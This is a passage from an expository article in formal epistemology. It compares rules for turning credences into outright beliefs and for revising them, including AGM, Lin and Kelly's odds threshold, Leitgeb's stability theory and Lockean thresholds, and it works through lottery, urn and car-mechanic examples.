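The most obvious way to revise beliefs without using numbers is to add the news to them and draw the consequences, provided that no contradiction results. The standard theory of belief revision builds on this idea. Philosophers call it AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Two of its postulates matter here:

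- **Inclusion:** the agent's new beliefs contain nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the news together.
- **Preservation:** if the news is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent keeps all of them.

An agent who satisfied both Preservation and Inclusion would avoid both riddles. Preservation prevents the first because a consistent belief set is always consistent with its own consequences. Inclusion prevents the second because it is equivalent to case reasoning as long as agents believe what they learn.

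But Preservation is hard to accept when beliefs are less than certain. Lin and Kelly test it on Keith Lehrer's 1965 story about an agent who knows that at most one of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford. Nogot produces car keys and a driving licence, while Havit does nothing. The agent has credence 0.60 that Nogot owns a Ford, 0.25 that Havit does and 0.15 that neither does, and the agent's strongest belief is that one of the two owns a Ford. The agent then learns that Nogot was only pretending.

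The news is consistent with the belief that one of them owns a Ford, so Preservation requires the agent to keep that belief. By closure, the agent must then conclude that the owner is Havit, even though there has been no sign that Havit owns a Ford. As in the earlier case of Alice, Bob and the Ford, the news has removed most of the support for the old belief, so it seems more reasonable to suspend judgement.

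In Lehrer's story, if Havit really does own a Ford, the agent's original belief was true and justified, but it wasn't knowledge because it depended too heavily on Nogot. Lin and Kelly explain this dependence by saying that the agent would give up the belief if they came to doubt that Nogot owned the car. If rationality required Preservation, no rational agent could be in that position. In a survey on PhilArchive, Konstantin Genin makes the more general point that Preservation rules out evidence that undercuts the reason for a belief without contradicting the belief itself.

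### The no-go theorem

Lin and Kelly prove that tracking conflicts with the two postulates in general. They call an acceptance rule sensible if it meets four conditions:

1. It never leads the agent to believe a contradiction.
2. It isn't sceptical. For each answer, there is some region of credences throughout which the agent believes that answer. An isolated point or a line doesn't count as a region.
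3. It isn't opinionated. There is some region throughout which the agent's strongest belief leaves two or more answers open.
4. It is corner-monotone. If the agent believes an answer, the agent still believes it as the credences move in a straight line towards certainty in it.

The theorem is that, for a question with at least three answers, no sensible rule that tracks conditioning satisfies both Inclusion and Preservation. AGM includes both postulates, so no sensible tracking rule is compatible with it.

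An example gives the idea of the proof. Suppose that when only H1 and H3 remain, an agent believes H1 if it is more than three times as probable as H3, and that the agent treats H2 and H3 the same way. Now suppose the agent's credences in H1, H2 and H3 are in the ratio 3.1 to 2.9 to 1, or about 0.44, 0.41 and 0.14.

If the agent learns that H2 is false, H1 is 3.1 times as probable as H3, so the agent believes H1. By Inclusion, the agent's earlier beliefs must have ruled out H3. If they had left H2 open, learning that H1 is false would have been consistent with them, and by Preservation the agent would have concluded H2. But H2 is only 2.9 times as probable as H3, so the agent doesn't believe H2 after conditioning. The earlier beliefs must therefore have ruled out H2 as well, so the agent believed H1 from the start. If the agent instead learns that H3 is false, Preservation requires the agent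 to keep believing H1, even though the odds of H1 to H2 are only 3.1 to 2.9.

The same reasoning works however close the two numbers are to 3. An agent with only H1 and H2 left must therefore believe whichever is more probable, and can suspend judgement only if they tie exactly. Different starting cut-offs change the ratio at which the agent may suspend judgement, but there is still only one such ratio. Lin and Kelly extend the argument to every pair of answers and then to the whole question, which shows that the rule is opinionated, contrary to the third condition.

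Two extreme rules show why the second and third conditions matter. One is to believe only what is certain, and the other is to believe whichever answer is most probable. Both track conditioning and satisfy Inclusion and Preservation, but the first is sceptical and the second is opinionated. Neither is much use to somebody who wants to narrow down the possibilities without always choosing one.

### Accepting by odds

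Lin and Kelly keep tracking and Inclusion but give up Preservation. Their odds-threshold rule uses a fixed number t above 1. The agent rejects an answer when the most probable answer is more than t times as probable as that answer, and believes the disjunction of the remaining answers.

The mechanic compares each part with the battery, using a threshold of t = 3. The battery is 0.60/0.22 ≈ 2.73 times as probable as the starter motor, so the starter motor stays open. It is 0.60/0.18 ≈ 3.33 times as probable as the fuel pump, so the mechanic rejects the pump. The mechanic's strongest belief is therefore "H1 or H2". A threshold below about 2.73 would lead the mechanic to believe H1, and a threshold of about 3.33 or more would leave all three parts open.

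Levi stated the rule in 1996 but saw no decision-theoretic justification for it. Lin and Kelly report in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic* (2012) that they found it independently through their work on Ockham's razor.

Lin and Kelly revise beliefs with a method that Yoav Shoham proposed in 1987. The agent ranks answers by plausibility, and the ranking can be partial, leaving some pairs unranked. When new information rules out some answers, the agent crosses them out and believes the disjunction of the remaining answers that no other remaining answer outranks.

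Shoham's method says nothing about where the ranking comes from. Lin and Kelly take it from the odds: one answer is more plausible than another when it is more than t times as probable. For the mechanic with t = 3, this gives a single comparison, that the battery is more plausible than the fuel pump. The starter motor is unranked relative to both. Here is what happens after each possible test that clears one part:

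| News | Credences in H1, H2, H3 | Odds rule on the new credences | Shoham revision | Inclusion and Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery is charged | 0, 0.55, 0.45 | H2 or H3 | H2 or H3 | H2 |
| Starter motor works | 0.77, 0, 0.23 | H1 | H1 | H1 |
| Fuel pump works | 0.73, 0.27, 0 | H1 or H2 | H1 or H2 | H1 or H2 |

The third and fourth columns agree in every row, as tracking requires. Conditioning on the news never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two answers that remain possible, so an order that depends only on those ratios stays the same, except that it loses the answers the news rules out.

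The mechanic who uses Shoham's method can revise beliefs using only the plausibility order, without remembering the credences. There are infinitely many ways to distribute credence over three answers, but only nineteen possible plausibility orders. The order still contains more information than a list of beliefs, because two mechanics who both believe "H1 or H2" may revise differently if they have different orders.

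The order also carries over from one revision to the next. Lin and Kelly prove that crossing out answers leaves exactly the order that the conditioned credences would have produced, so the agent can revise this way after every test. Genin notes on PhilArchive that AGM lacks this feature. AGM takes a belief set and a ranking but returns only a new belief set, which leaves later revisions largely undetermined.

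The rule avoids both riddles. If the agent has already rejected an answer, learning that it is false doesn't change which answer is most probable or any of the relevant ratios, so the agent's beliefs stay the same. In the lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, an agent with t = 1.5 believes that ticket 1 will win and still believes it after the withdrawal, because ticket 1 is still twice as probable as ticket 2.

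All this assumes that the evidence only excludes answers. Suppose the mechanic hears a clicking noise that is ten times as likely with a failed starter motor as with either of the other faults. The noise excludes nothing, but it raises the credence in H2 to about 0.74 and lowers the credence in H1 to about 0.20. The odds rule now gives H2. The mechanic couldn't have worked this out from the old plausibility order, because the noise changed the ratios between the credences.

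One can deal with such evidence by asking a finer question, whose answers also specify whether the noise is heard. Goodman and Salow show that a finer question can leave someone able to believe very little. If someone is about to watch a fair coin land 100 times, only a question about the exact sequence lets every observation simply rule out answers. All the sequences are equally probable, so the odds rule rejects none of them, and the observer can't even believe that there will be at most 90 heads.

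### Why tracking leads to odds

The single-threshold rule is one of a family of rules. An agent can set a different threshold for rejecting each answer, for instance because some faults are more dangerous to overlook. If the mechanic rejects the starter motor at odds of 2.5 but the fuel pump only at odds of 4, the strongest belief becomes "H1 or H3". The agent can also weight answers by how informative they are, an idea that comes from Levi. For example, "Quantum mechanics is true" is much more informative than "some other theory is true".

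In the most general version, each ordered pair of answers has its own threshold, and one answer is more plausible than the other when the ratio of their credences exceeds that threshold. Lin and Kelly's representation theorem shows that any acceptance rule based on Shoham's plausibility orders is corner-monotone and tracks conditioning if and only if its orders come from odds thresholds of this kind.

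To see why, suppose an agent learns that either Hi or Hj is true. Shoham's method compares these two answers as it did before, and tracking requires the result to match what the rule gives for the new credences. With only two answers left, those credences depend only on the ratio of Hi's credence to Hj's, so the comparison does too. Corner-monotonicity then ensures that if one ratio is high enough for Hi to count as more plausible, every higher ratio is too, so there is a threshold.

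The theorem assumes plausibility orders from the outset, so it doesn't show that every conceivable tracking rule uses odds. A related result by Lin and Kelly drops this assumption and starts from Ernest Adams's logic of conditionals, which includes both of the principles behind the riddles. They count an agent as accepting "if A, then B" when conditioning on A would lead the agent to believe B. Any consistent and corner-monotone rule that obeys Adams's logic must then let the agent believe a single answer exactly when the odds of each rival against it are low enough. The result doesn't determine when the agent may narrow the question down to several answers.

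### Is Preservation worth keeping?

The first row of the table shows a drawback of giving up Preservation. The mechanic believed that the fuel pump was fine, and may have told the owner so. Then the battery turned out to be charged, which is consistent with that belief, yet the mechanic had to give the belief up. Leitgeb designed his theory to prevent this. His defenders can say that the mechanic should never have formed a belief that was so easily lost.

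Lin and Kelly consider the suggestion that agents should never believe anything they would stop believing after conditioning on compatible evidence. They reply that no sensible rule can enforce this, satisfy both postulates and track conditioning. Leitgeb can accept that result and settle for less than full tracking. According to Mierzewski, revised beliefs on Leitgeb's theory remain stable given the new credences but need not be the strongest stable ones.

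Giving up tracking also has a drawback. Suppose a mechanic believes "H1 or H2", finds the battery charged and, following Preservation, concludes that the starter motor has failed. A colleague who arrives after the test has the same evidence and credences, 0.55 in the starter motor and 0.45 in the pump, but suspends judgement under the odds rule with t = 3. If the mechanic formed the original belief by the same rule, the two now differ only because the mechanic already believed "H1 or H2". A defender of Preservation must hold that having believed something is a reason to go on believing it. Kelly and Lin (2021), in *Beliefs, Probabilities, and Their Coherent Correspondence*, later made this kind of agreement over time part of what it is for beliefs and credences to cohere.

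Preservation also faces counterexamples that don't involve credences. Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* adapts one from Robert Stalnaker. Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. They learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, so they stop believing anything about the nationality of either, but still believe that Satie is French. They then learn that Verdi and Satie are compatriots too. This is consistent with what they believe, since Verdi might be French. Preservation requires them to keep the belief about Satie and conclude that all three are French. But it seems at least as reasonable to wonder whether all three are Italian.

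Supporters of Preservation can reply that it is an ideal with a limited scope. Lin shows that they need some such limit anyway. Suppose someone believed A, learned something unrelated, and switched to believing not-A for no good reason. Later, remembering the mistake, they learn another unrelated fact. Preservation requires them to keep believing not-A, though it would be sensible to go back to A. So even its supporters can't say that a rational person always satisfies it. They could apply it only to people who don't think they have ever violated it, but that would exempt almost everybody. They could instead restrict it to perfectly rational agents, or to cases where other things are equal, but they would then have to explain what it requires of ordinary people.

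The last option brings the two sides closer together, because the odds rule often satisfies Preservation. Suppose the credences are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 and t is 3. The agent rejects H3 because each of the other answers is 4.5 times as probable. If the agent then learns that H1 is false, H2 is still 4.5 times as probable as H3, so the agent believes H2, as Preservation requires. The mechanic's belief was different because only the battery was more probable than the fuel pump by the required margin. An agent keeps a belief after learning something compatible with it when every answer the belief leaves open is more plausible than every answer it rules out. The plausibility order shows which beliefs meet this condition.

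Goodman and Salow also reject Preservation. Their objection to the odds rule is instead that it can require belief in something very improbable, as in their example of the computer that will probably start. The more answers there are, the lower the probability can be. If t is 3 and there are three answers, an agent who believes one of them always has a credence above 0.60 in it. With 100 answers, a credence just above 1/34, or about 0.03, can be enough.

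Lin and Kelly tolerate this consequence because they take accepting a proposition to be a modest commitment. For Levi, accepting a proposition meant treating it as certain, which would make it reckless to accept anything so improbable. For Lin and Kelly, the accepted propositions only describe the agent's credences in a useful way, relative to a question, and the agent doesn't condition on them. Accepting "The computer is broken" then means that this answer is far more probable than any single rival. This makes the belief less alarming, but it also limits what the agent can do with it. A technician who dismantled the computer because of this belief would be making a mistake, and would have to recheck the credences to discover it.

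## How stable beliefs change with evidence

Leitgeb uses stable propositions to revise beliefs in a way that satisfies Preservation, which Lin and Kelly give up. But the revised beliefs don't always match those his stability rule gives for the conditioned credences.

### A revision plan from nested propositions

An agent's stable propositions are nested, so the agent can move from a stronger one to a weaker one when evidence rules out the stronger. Initially, the agent's strongest belief is the strongest stable proposition. When the agent learns E, it finds the strongest stable proposition S that is consistent with E, and its new strongest belief is "S and E". Revision methods built on nested propositions in this way satisfy the AGM postulates, including Preservation and Inclusion.

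For the mechanic with credences of 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18, the stable propositions at r = 0.5 are H1, "H1 or H2" and the certain proposition that one of the three parts has failed. If the battery is charged, which rules out H1, the mechanic falls back on "H1 or H2" and concludes that the starter motor has failed. Applying the stability rule to the updated credences leads to the same conclusion, because conditioning raises the credence in H2 to 0.55. This fallback plan and the rule also agree after a test that rules out a fault in either of the other parts.

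They don't always agree for the less certain mechanic, whose credences are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and whose strongest belief is "H1 or H2":

| News | Credences in H1, H2, H3 | AGM plan | Stability rule on the new credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery is charged | 0, 0.58, 0.42 | H2 | H2 |
| Starter motor works | 0.62, 0, 0.38 | H1 | H1 |
| Fuel pump works | 0.53, 0.47, 0 | H1 or H2 | H1 |

The example in the last row is Mierzewski's. The mechanic already believed that the pump was fine, so the test changes no beliefs under the AGM plan. But the test raises the credence in H1 above 1/2, which makes H1 stable, so the stability rule now requires the mechanic to believe it. This violates Inclusion because H1 doesn't follow from the old beliefs and the test result.

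Lin and Kelly's no-go theorem implies that the AGM plan must sometimes give a different belief from conditioning on the evidence and reapplying the stability rule. When they differ, reapplying the rule always gives the stronger belief. If S is stable before the agent learns E, "S and E" is stable afterwards, because any further evidence consistent with "S and E" leaves S above the threshold. The AGM plan therefore always gives a stable belief, but there may be a stronger one.

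Mierzewski (2018) showed in *Probabilistic Stability* that raising r, so that a narrow lead like H1's no longer counts, doesn't restore agreement in general. For the first mechanic, it even creates a mismatch. At r = 0.75, the only stable proposition is the certain one, so if the starter motor works, the AGM plan leaves both the battery and the pump open. But the credence in H1 is then 0.77, so the stability rule gives H1.

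### Letting the Lockean threshold move

Leitgeb keeps AGM by relying on his later Humean thesis, which allows any stable proposition to be the strongest belief. Following the AGM plan then never leads to a strongest belief that the thesis forbids. After the pump test, the less certain mechanic is allowed to keep "H1 or H2" as the strongest belief.

But the beliefs must also fit a Lockean threshold, which may have to change. Before any test, the less certain mechanic believes "H1 or H2", with credence 0.75, but not "H1 or H3", with credence 0.65, so the threshold is above 0.65. If the battery is charged, the AGM plan leads the mechanic to believe H2 with credence 0.58, so the threshold must fall to 0.58 or lower.

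The test gives the mechanic no obvious reason to lower the threshold for belief. Leitgeb lets stakes and attention influence the threshold, but a wrong diagnosis may matter just as much after the mechanic finds the battery charged. Mierzewski argues that the shift is hard to motivate unless one accepts the AGM postulates as requirements of rationality. Leitgeb accepts them, so his position is consistent, but it can't persuade someone who rejects Preservation because of cases like Lehrer's, in which new evidence removes most of the support for an old belief.

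The Humean thesis also permits AGM revision but doesn't require it, so the mechanic's credences and starting beliefs don't determine what to believe next. They would if the mechanic's revisions had to track conditioning.

### Revising after forgetting the credences

AGM revision fits conditioning more closely if the agent has forgotten the original credences and remembers only the nested propositions. Mierzewski reconstructs credences for such an agent using the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a set of credences is

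−Σ c(x) log c(x),

where the sum runs over the answers. It is highest when all the answers are equally probable, so choosing the credences with the highest entropy means favouring no answer more than the available information requires. The method has three steps:

1. Find all the credences that would produce the agent's nested propositions under the stability rule.
2. Choose the ones with the highest entropy.
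3. Condition them on the news and apply the stability rule.

Mierzewski proved that the result is always an AGM revision. In the less certain mechanic's case, the nested propositions are "H1 or H2" and the certain proposition. Neither distinguishes H1 from H2, so the reconstructed credences in H1 and H2 are equal. If the mechanic learns that the pump works, each has a credence of 1/2 and neither is stable alone, so the mechanic still believes only "H1 or H2". If the mechanic learns that the battery is charged, H2 is more probable than H3, so the mechanic believes H2. Both results match the AGM plan.

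This is a good account of someone who uses outright beliefs to avoid remembering numbers. It doesn't show that the AGM plan tracks the mechanic's actual credences, because the reconstruction discards the information that H1 was initially slightly more probable than H2. A mechanic who remembers that has a reason to favour the battery after the pump test.

### Letting the stability rule determine the revision

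One could also keep the stability rule and accept whatever revisions it produces. The agent conditions its probabilities on the new evidence and then believes the strongest stable proposition. This is tracking in more than a trivial sense only if the revisions can be described without referring to the probabilities. Mierzewski's 2025 representation theorem describes them this way.

The theorem concerns strongest-stable-set operators, which are functions that take each possible piece of evidence E to the strongest proposition that is stable after conditioning on E. The last column of the table gives three values of one such function. Suppose we have a complete list of what an agent would believe on each possible piece of evidence, but no credences. The theorem states exactly when some set of credences would produce that list under the stability rule.

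A plausibility order like Lin and Kelly's can't reproduce these revisions. The less certain mechanic initially believes "H1 or H2", so the order would have to rank no answer above either of them. That ranking would stay the same after the pump test rules out H3, so the mechanic would still believe "H1 or H2", whereas the stability rule gives H1. The results differ because an order compares answers two at a time, while the stability rule compares an answer with the total probability of the answers outside the belief. H1's lead over H2 is too small to support believing H1 alone while H3 is open, but it is enough once H3 is ruled out.

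These revisions satisfy a strong principle called Rational Monotonicity at every stability threshold, whereas Lin and Kelly's rule violates it. The principle says that if an agent who learned A would believe C and would not disbelieve B, then the agent would also believe C after learning both A and B. This extends Preservation to beliefs the agent would have after learning something.

What fails is the Or rule, which is a form of case reasoning. Under this rule, if an agent would believe C on learning A and would also believe C on learning B, the agent should believe C on learning "A or B". Mierzewski's counterexample is an urn with four red balls, three green and three blue. Someone draws a ball at random, and r is 0.5:

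- If the agent learns that the ball is green, the agent believes it isn't blue.
- If the agent learns that the ball isn't green, the probability of red rises to 4/7, or about 0.57. The agent believes the ball is red, and so that it isn't blue.
- Before learning either, the agent has no stable belief except the certain one, and so doesn't believe that the ball isn't blue.

The agent would therefore believe "not blue" whether the ball turned out to be green or not, but doesn't believe it now. This looks worse because the agent doesn't believe "not blue" at the present credence of 0.70, yet would believe it at 0.57 after learning that the ball isn't green. At every threshold, the Or rule fails for a whole region of credences, not just in this example.

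The less certain mechanic's revisions also violate a principle called Cut. The mechanic believes that the pump is fine, and would believe H1 on learning that it is fine, but doesn't yet believe H1. In most systems of defeasible reasoning, the mechanic could infer H1 without waiting for the test.

Mierzewski doesn't say whether these failures are irrational, but offers some considerations in their defence. Lin and Kelly's theorem suggests that a sensible tracking rule can't satisfy both Rational Monotonicity and the Or rule, so perhaps we must give up one of them. Supposing that the ball isn't green also differs from learning it. An agent who reasons through both cases and reaches the same conclusion in each seems to have no reason to withhold it. But if the conditionals describe what the agent would believe after receiving certain information, the agent may reasonably wait for that information.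 This second reading fits the mechanic example well, because a test that clears the pump improves the evidence for the battery.

### What the representation theorem requires

At r = 0.5, the proof reduces the agent's whole revision plan to comparisons between an answer x and a proposition X that excludes it. An agent who learned "x or X" would conclude x exactly when c(x) is greater than c(X). Given a few basic conditions, including Rational Monotonicity, these comparisons determine what the agent would believe on any other evidence.

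To ensure that some set of credences satisfies all the comparisons at once, Mierzewski uses a cancellation condition adapted from Dana Scott's work on comparative probability. For example, suppose an agent would choose x over "a or b", and y over "c or d". Then x and y together must be more probable than a, b, c and d together. The agent must therefore also choose either x over "a or c", or y over "b or d", since otherwise a, b, c and d together would be at least as probable as x and y. The theorem needs a stronger condition of this kind, covering lists of any length. Mierzewski then extends the result to every rational stability threshold and shows that different thresholds produce different classes of revision plans.

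This meets Lin and Kelly's demand for a description that doesn't mention probabilities, but Mierzewski acknowledges that the conditions implicitly encode much probabilistic structure. They also save an agent little effort. With n answers, there are n(2^(n−1) − 1) comparisons between an answer and a set of its rivals, which is 9 for the mechanic's question and more than ten million for a question with 20 answers. Many of these comparisons follow from others, but remembering the 20 credences would still be much easier. For the same question, Lin and Kelly's order needs at most 380 comparisons between pairs of answers.

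### The golden threshold

The Lockean rule departs from AGM in the opposite direction. In *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, Shear and Fitelson (2018) consider an agent who conditions on the evidence and believes everything with a credence of at least t, using the same t before and after learning it. Such an agent always satisfies Inclusion. If X has a credence of at least t given E, then "if E, then X" already had a credence of at least t, so the agent already believed that conditional and could deduce X from it on learning E.

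Preservation can fail even if the agent's beliefs are closed and consistent both before and after the news. In Shear and Fitelson's example, an urn contains four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. With t = 0.85, an agent who is about to draw an object believes only that it won't be a red square, which has a probability of 0.9. When the agent learns that the object is red, that probability falls to 2/3, so the agent drops the belief. Under AGM, the agent would keep the belief and conclude that the object is a red circle.

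Their main theorem places a limit on such failures. Suppose the agent's initial beliefs satisfy the Lockean rule with threshold t and are closed and consistent. If the revision violates Preservation, t must be below 1 and strictly above

(√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

This number is the inverse of the golden ratio. It enters through a short calculation. Suppose the agent believes X, learns E, which is consistent with the agent's beliefs, and stops believing X. Three things follow:

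1. The agent didn't already believe E, because with closed beliefs, learning something already believed never destroys a belief. So c(E) < t.
2. The agent no longer believes X, so c(X and E) < t × c(E), which is less than t².
3. The agent didn't believe "not both X and E", since that together with X would have ruled out E. So 1 − c(X and E) < t, which means that c(X and E) > 1 − t.

Together, the last two lines give 1 − t < t², which is true only when t is above 0.618.

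Shear and Fitelson infer that Lockean revision satisfies all six basic AGM postulates if the initial beliefs are closed and consistent and the threshold is at most 0.618. This is right when the news is consistent with those beliefs, but when the news contradicts them, one must also assume that the revised beliefs are closed and consistent. Suppose the four possible answers to a question have credences of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.6. The agent believes the first answer, and the initial beliefs are closed and consistent. If the agent learns that the first answer is false, the credence in each of the others rises to 1/3. For any two of them, the credence that one or the other is true is then 2/3, so the agent believes all three of these "either-or" claims, which can't all be true.

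The agreement with AGM also covers fewer agents than it might seem to. Closure and a Lockean threshold together limit how many answers can stay open. If t is at or below 0.618, each open answer needs a credence above 0.38, so an agent can have closed and consistent beliefs only after narrowing the question down to one or two answers.

The same number matters for agents whose beliefs aren't closed, but their threshold has to be above it to ensure that learning one belief can't make them believe the negation of another. If X and E each have a credence of at least t, the credence in X given E is at least (2t − 1)/t. When t is above 0.618, this is greater than 1 − t, so an agent who learns E can't come to believe that X is false. At lower thresholds, such reversals are possible. Suppose three answers A, B and C have credences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and t is 0.6. The agent believes both "A or B"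 and "A or C". On learning "A or B", the agent comes to believe B, and so disbelieves "A or C". Goodman and Salow compare several principles of belief revision and find that a Lockean agent is sure to satisfy only the one that rules out such reversals.

Shear and Fitelson's two results support thresholds on opposite sides of 0.618, so it is better understood as a boundary than as a non-arbitrary threshold, which is how they present it.

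They also prove that when a Lockean agent with closed and consistent initial beliefs violates Preservation, it ends up with strictly fewer beliefs than under AGM. They conclude that AGM takes greater epistemic risks. By that standard, the stability rule is riskier still. If the less certain mechanic keeps a fixed Lockean threshold of 0.75, a test that clears one part never settles which of the other two has failed. Under the AGM plan, two of the three tests settle it, and under the stability rule all three do.

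### Changing the credences as little as possible

Shear and Fitelson's main theorem applies only to agents whose initial beliefs are closed. Flaminio and colleagues identify which credences make this possible. If every answer has nonzero credence, an agent can have closed Lockean beliefs that go beyond what is certain exactly when the credences contain a step. A step is an answer that is more probable than all the less probable answers combined, provided there is at least one less probable answer. Credences of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 have steps at 0.6 and 0.3. The agent can therefore believe the first answer, with a threshold of 0.6, or the disjunction of the first two, with a threshold of 0.9. Apart from the certain proposition, these are also the stable propositions at r = 0.5, as we would expect from Leitgeb's theorem.

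They then propose a gentler way of changing credences than conditioning, which raises the credence in the news to 1. An agent who already believes the news changes nothing, and an agent who doesn't believe it raises their credence in it only to the Lockean threshold t. The answers compatible with the news keep their probabilities relative to one another, and so do the incompatible answers. This is a case of Jeffrey conditioning, Richard Jeffrey's method for learning from uncertain evidence. Of all the ways to give the news a credence of t, this one changes the old credences least, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

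Suppose the first mechanic has a threshold of 0.82 and believes "H1 or H2". The mechanic then gets news that the battery is charged. This raises the credence in "H2 or H3" from 0.40 to 0.82, and the credences in H1, H2 and H3 become 0.18, 0.45 and 0.37. The mechanic now believes "H2 or H3" and no longer believes that the pump is fine, so Preservation fails.

This small change in credences can therefore lead to a large change in beliefs. Flaminio and colleagues prove that when the news wasn't already believed and the revised beliefs are closed, the strongest belief is the news itself, so the agent keeps an old belief only if it follows from the news. Useful evidence can also have no effect under this method. The mechanic begins with a credence of 0.82 that the pump is fine, so a successful test of the pump changes nothing, although it should make the mechanic more confident that the battery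 is flat.

*Probabilistic Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2026) returns to the mismatch between the AGM plan and the stability rule. It builds on work by James Delgrande and colleagues, who asked in 2025 whether the two would agree if the agent raised the credence in the news to some number s below 1. Sometimes they do. For example, if the less certain mechanic doesn't fully trust the pump test and raises the credence that the pump is fine only to 0.90, the credences become 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10. H1 is still below 1/2, so the stability rule gives "H1 or H2", just as the AGM plan does. In this example, the mismatch appears only if s is above about 0.94.

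In other cases no value of s works. Suppose four answers have credences of 0.50, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05. At r = 0.5, the agent's strongest belief is that one of the first three is true. The agent then learns that the answer is one of the first two. Under the AGM plan, the new strongest belief should be "the first or the second". That belief is stable only when s is above 0.75, but then the first answer alone has a credence above 1/2 and is stable too.

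Flaminio and colleagues therefore let the agent adopt a stronger belief than the AGM plan gives. They find the lowest range of values for s over which the AGM plan's result is stable and the strongest stable proposition stays the same, and set s at the middle of that range. If the agent already believes the news, nothing changes. In the example the range runs from 0.75 to 1, so s is 0.875 and the agent believes the first answer. Unlike the method based on Delgrande's work, theirs works for any consistent news. However, it doesn't satisfy Inclusion, since the agent comes to believe the first answer even though its old beliefs and the news leave the second open.

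## Why closed beliefs depend on how the question is divided

The rules that keep closure have all turned out to depend on the choice of question, including Leitgeb's in the fair lottery and Goodman and Salow's in the computer example. Two theorems suggest that the problem comes from closure itself, when combined with belief in things that are less than certain, so a cleverer rule would not avoid it.

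### Judging propositions one at a time

Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, ask whether a rule for turning credences into beliefs can meet four conditions:

1. The rule gives a belief set for any credences that obey the probability axioms.
2. The belief set is always consistent and closed.
3. Whether the agent believes a proposition depends only on the agent's credence in that proposition.
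4. If all the agent's credences are 0 or 1, the agent believes exactly the propositions with credence 1.

They prove that, on a rich enough set of propositions, the only rule that meets all four conditions is to believe only what is certain. If the second condition also required the agent, for each proposition, to believe either it or its negation, no rule would meet all four. The third condition allows a separate threshold for each proposition, so varying the thresholds as Dorst does can't preserve closure.

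The mechanic's three answers show why the conditions clash. Suppose a credence of 0.90 is enough for believing "H1 or H2", and let the credences be 0.90 in H1, 0 in H2 and 0.10 in H3. The mechanic believes "H1 or H2" and is certain that H2 is false, so by closure believes H1. By the third condition, 0.90 is then enough for believing H1 whatever the other credences are. Similar steps show that it is enough for every other proposition that could be true or false.

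Now let the credences be 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. "H1 or H2" and "H1 or H3" each have a credence of 0.90, so the mechanic believes both and, by closure, also believes H1. So 0.80 is enough for belief as well. By the same reasoning, credences of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 make 0.60 enough, and credences of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40 then make 0.20 enough. But if 0.20 is enough, a mechanic with credences of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60 believes both H1 and H2, which can't both be true. Each round doubles the gap between the credence and 1, so any starting credence below 1 eventually leads to a contradiction.

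Dietrich and List reached the theorem differently, through research on group decisions. Suppose three experts vote on three claims and each rejects a different one. Every claim has two-thirds support, but nobody accepts all three. If we replace the experts with three equally likely possibilities, the vote shares become credences and the group's problem becomes a small lottery paradox. Earlier work had shown that a group that votes on each claim separately, and whose verdicts are always consistent and closed, must accept only what some fixed set of members all accept. Credences record how much support a claim has but not who supports it, so the fixed set has to include everybody, and unanimous support corresponds to a credence of 1. The same general result about voting also implies Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's rankings meets a few plausible conditions without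 making one person a dictator.

*Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (Wang and Kim 2023) gives an exact condition for how rich the set of propositions has to be for groups, and its proof also covers a single agent. A chain of inferences must lead from each proposition to its own negation. Each step may use other propositions in the set as extra premises, provided they are consistent with the step's starting point and do not establish its conclusion by themselves. In the mechanic's case, H1 entails not-H2, not-H2 together with not-H1 entails H3, and H3 entails not-H1.

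In the preface paradox, no such chain exists if the set contains only the author's twenty-two independent claims and their negations. The author can then believe each claim at a threshold of 0.9, and these beliefs are consistent and closed within that set. The paradox appears when we add the conjunction of all the claims, and the theorem applies once the set contains every combination of them.

### Which condition to give up

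Dietrich and List consider giving up each condition in turn. The fourth is hard to reject, and they see no principled way to restrict which credences an agent may have. The remaining candidates for giving up are closure and the third condition.

Someone who gives up closure can still have consistent beliefs, but only with a high enough threshold. Dietrich and List show that, with n answers and all their combinations, beliefs are sure to be consistent if each has a credence above (n − 1)/n. This is 2/3 for the mechanic's three answers, but about 0.95 for twenty-two. A defender of the Lockean rule who insists on consistency must therefore also consider how finely the question is divided, though one who tolerates some inconsistency need not. If every belief has a credence above 0.9, for example, no ten of them can contradict one another, however many answers there are.

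Dietrich and List think the most palatable option is to give up the third condition, so that belief in a proposition can depend on credences in other relevant propositions. Leitgeb does this, as do Lin and Kelly. Another way is to consider propositions in a fixed order, accepting each one that follows from those already accepted, or that is consistent with them and has a credence at or above a threshold. The order can change the conclusion. For example, the less certain mechanic has credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in H1, H2 and H3. With a threshold of 0.60, the mechanic concludes that the battery is flat after starting with "H1 or H2" and "H1 or H3", but that the starter motor has failed after starting with "H2 or H3" and "H1 or H2".

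Another option needs no order and chooses the belief set closest to the credences. Each proposition gets the value 1 if the agent believes it and 0 if not, and the distance is the sum of the differences between these values and the credences. If the belief set must also settle every proposition, this amounts to believing the most probable answer, so the result depends on what counts as an answer.

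### Lotteries made from any question

Several philosophers tried to keep closure by saying that high probability is enough for belief unless a condition called a defeater applies. John Pollock's defeater applies to every member of an inconsistent set of highly probable propositions if removing any one member would make the set consistent. This blocks the belief that a given lottery ticket will lose.

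Douven and Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, show that Pollock's defeater blocks far too many beliefs. Their argument pairs any proposition X that is above the threshold but not certain with a large, unrelated lottery. For each ticket, the claim "Either X is false or this ticket will lose" is highly probable, because the ticket will very probably lose. But if X is true, these claims together imply that no ticket will win. X therefore belongs to an inconsistent set of the kind Pollock describes, so the defeater applies to X and the agent may believe only what is certain.

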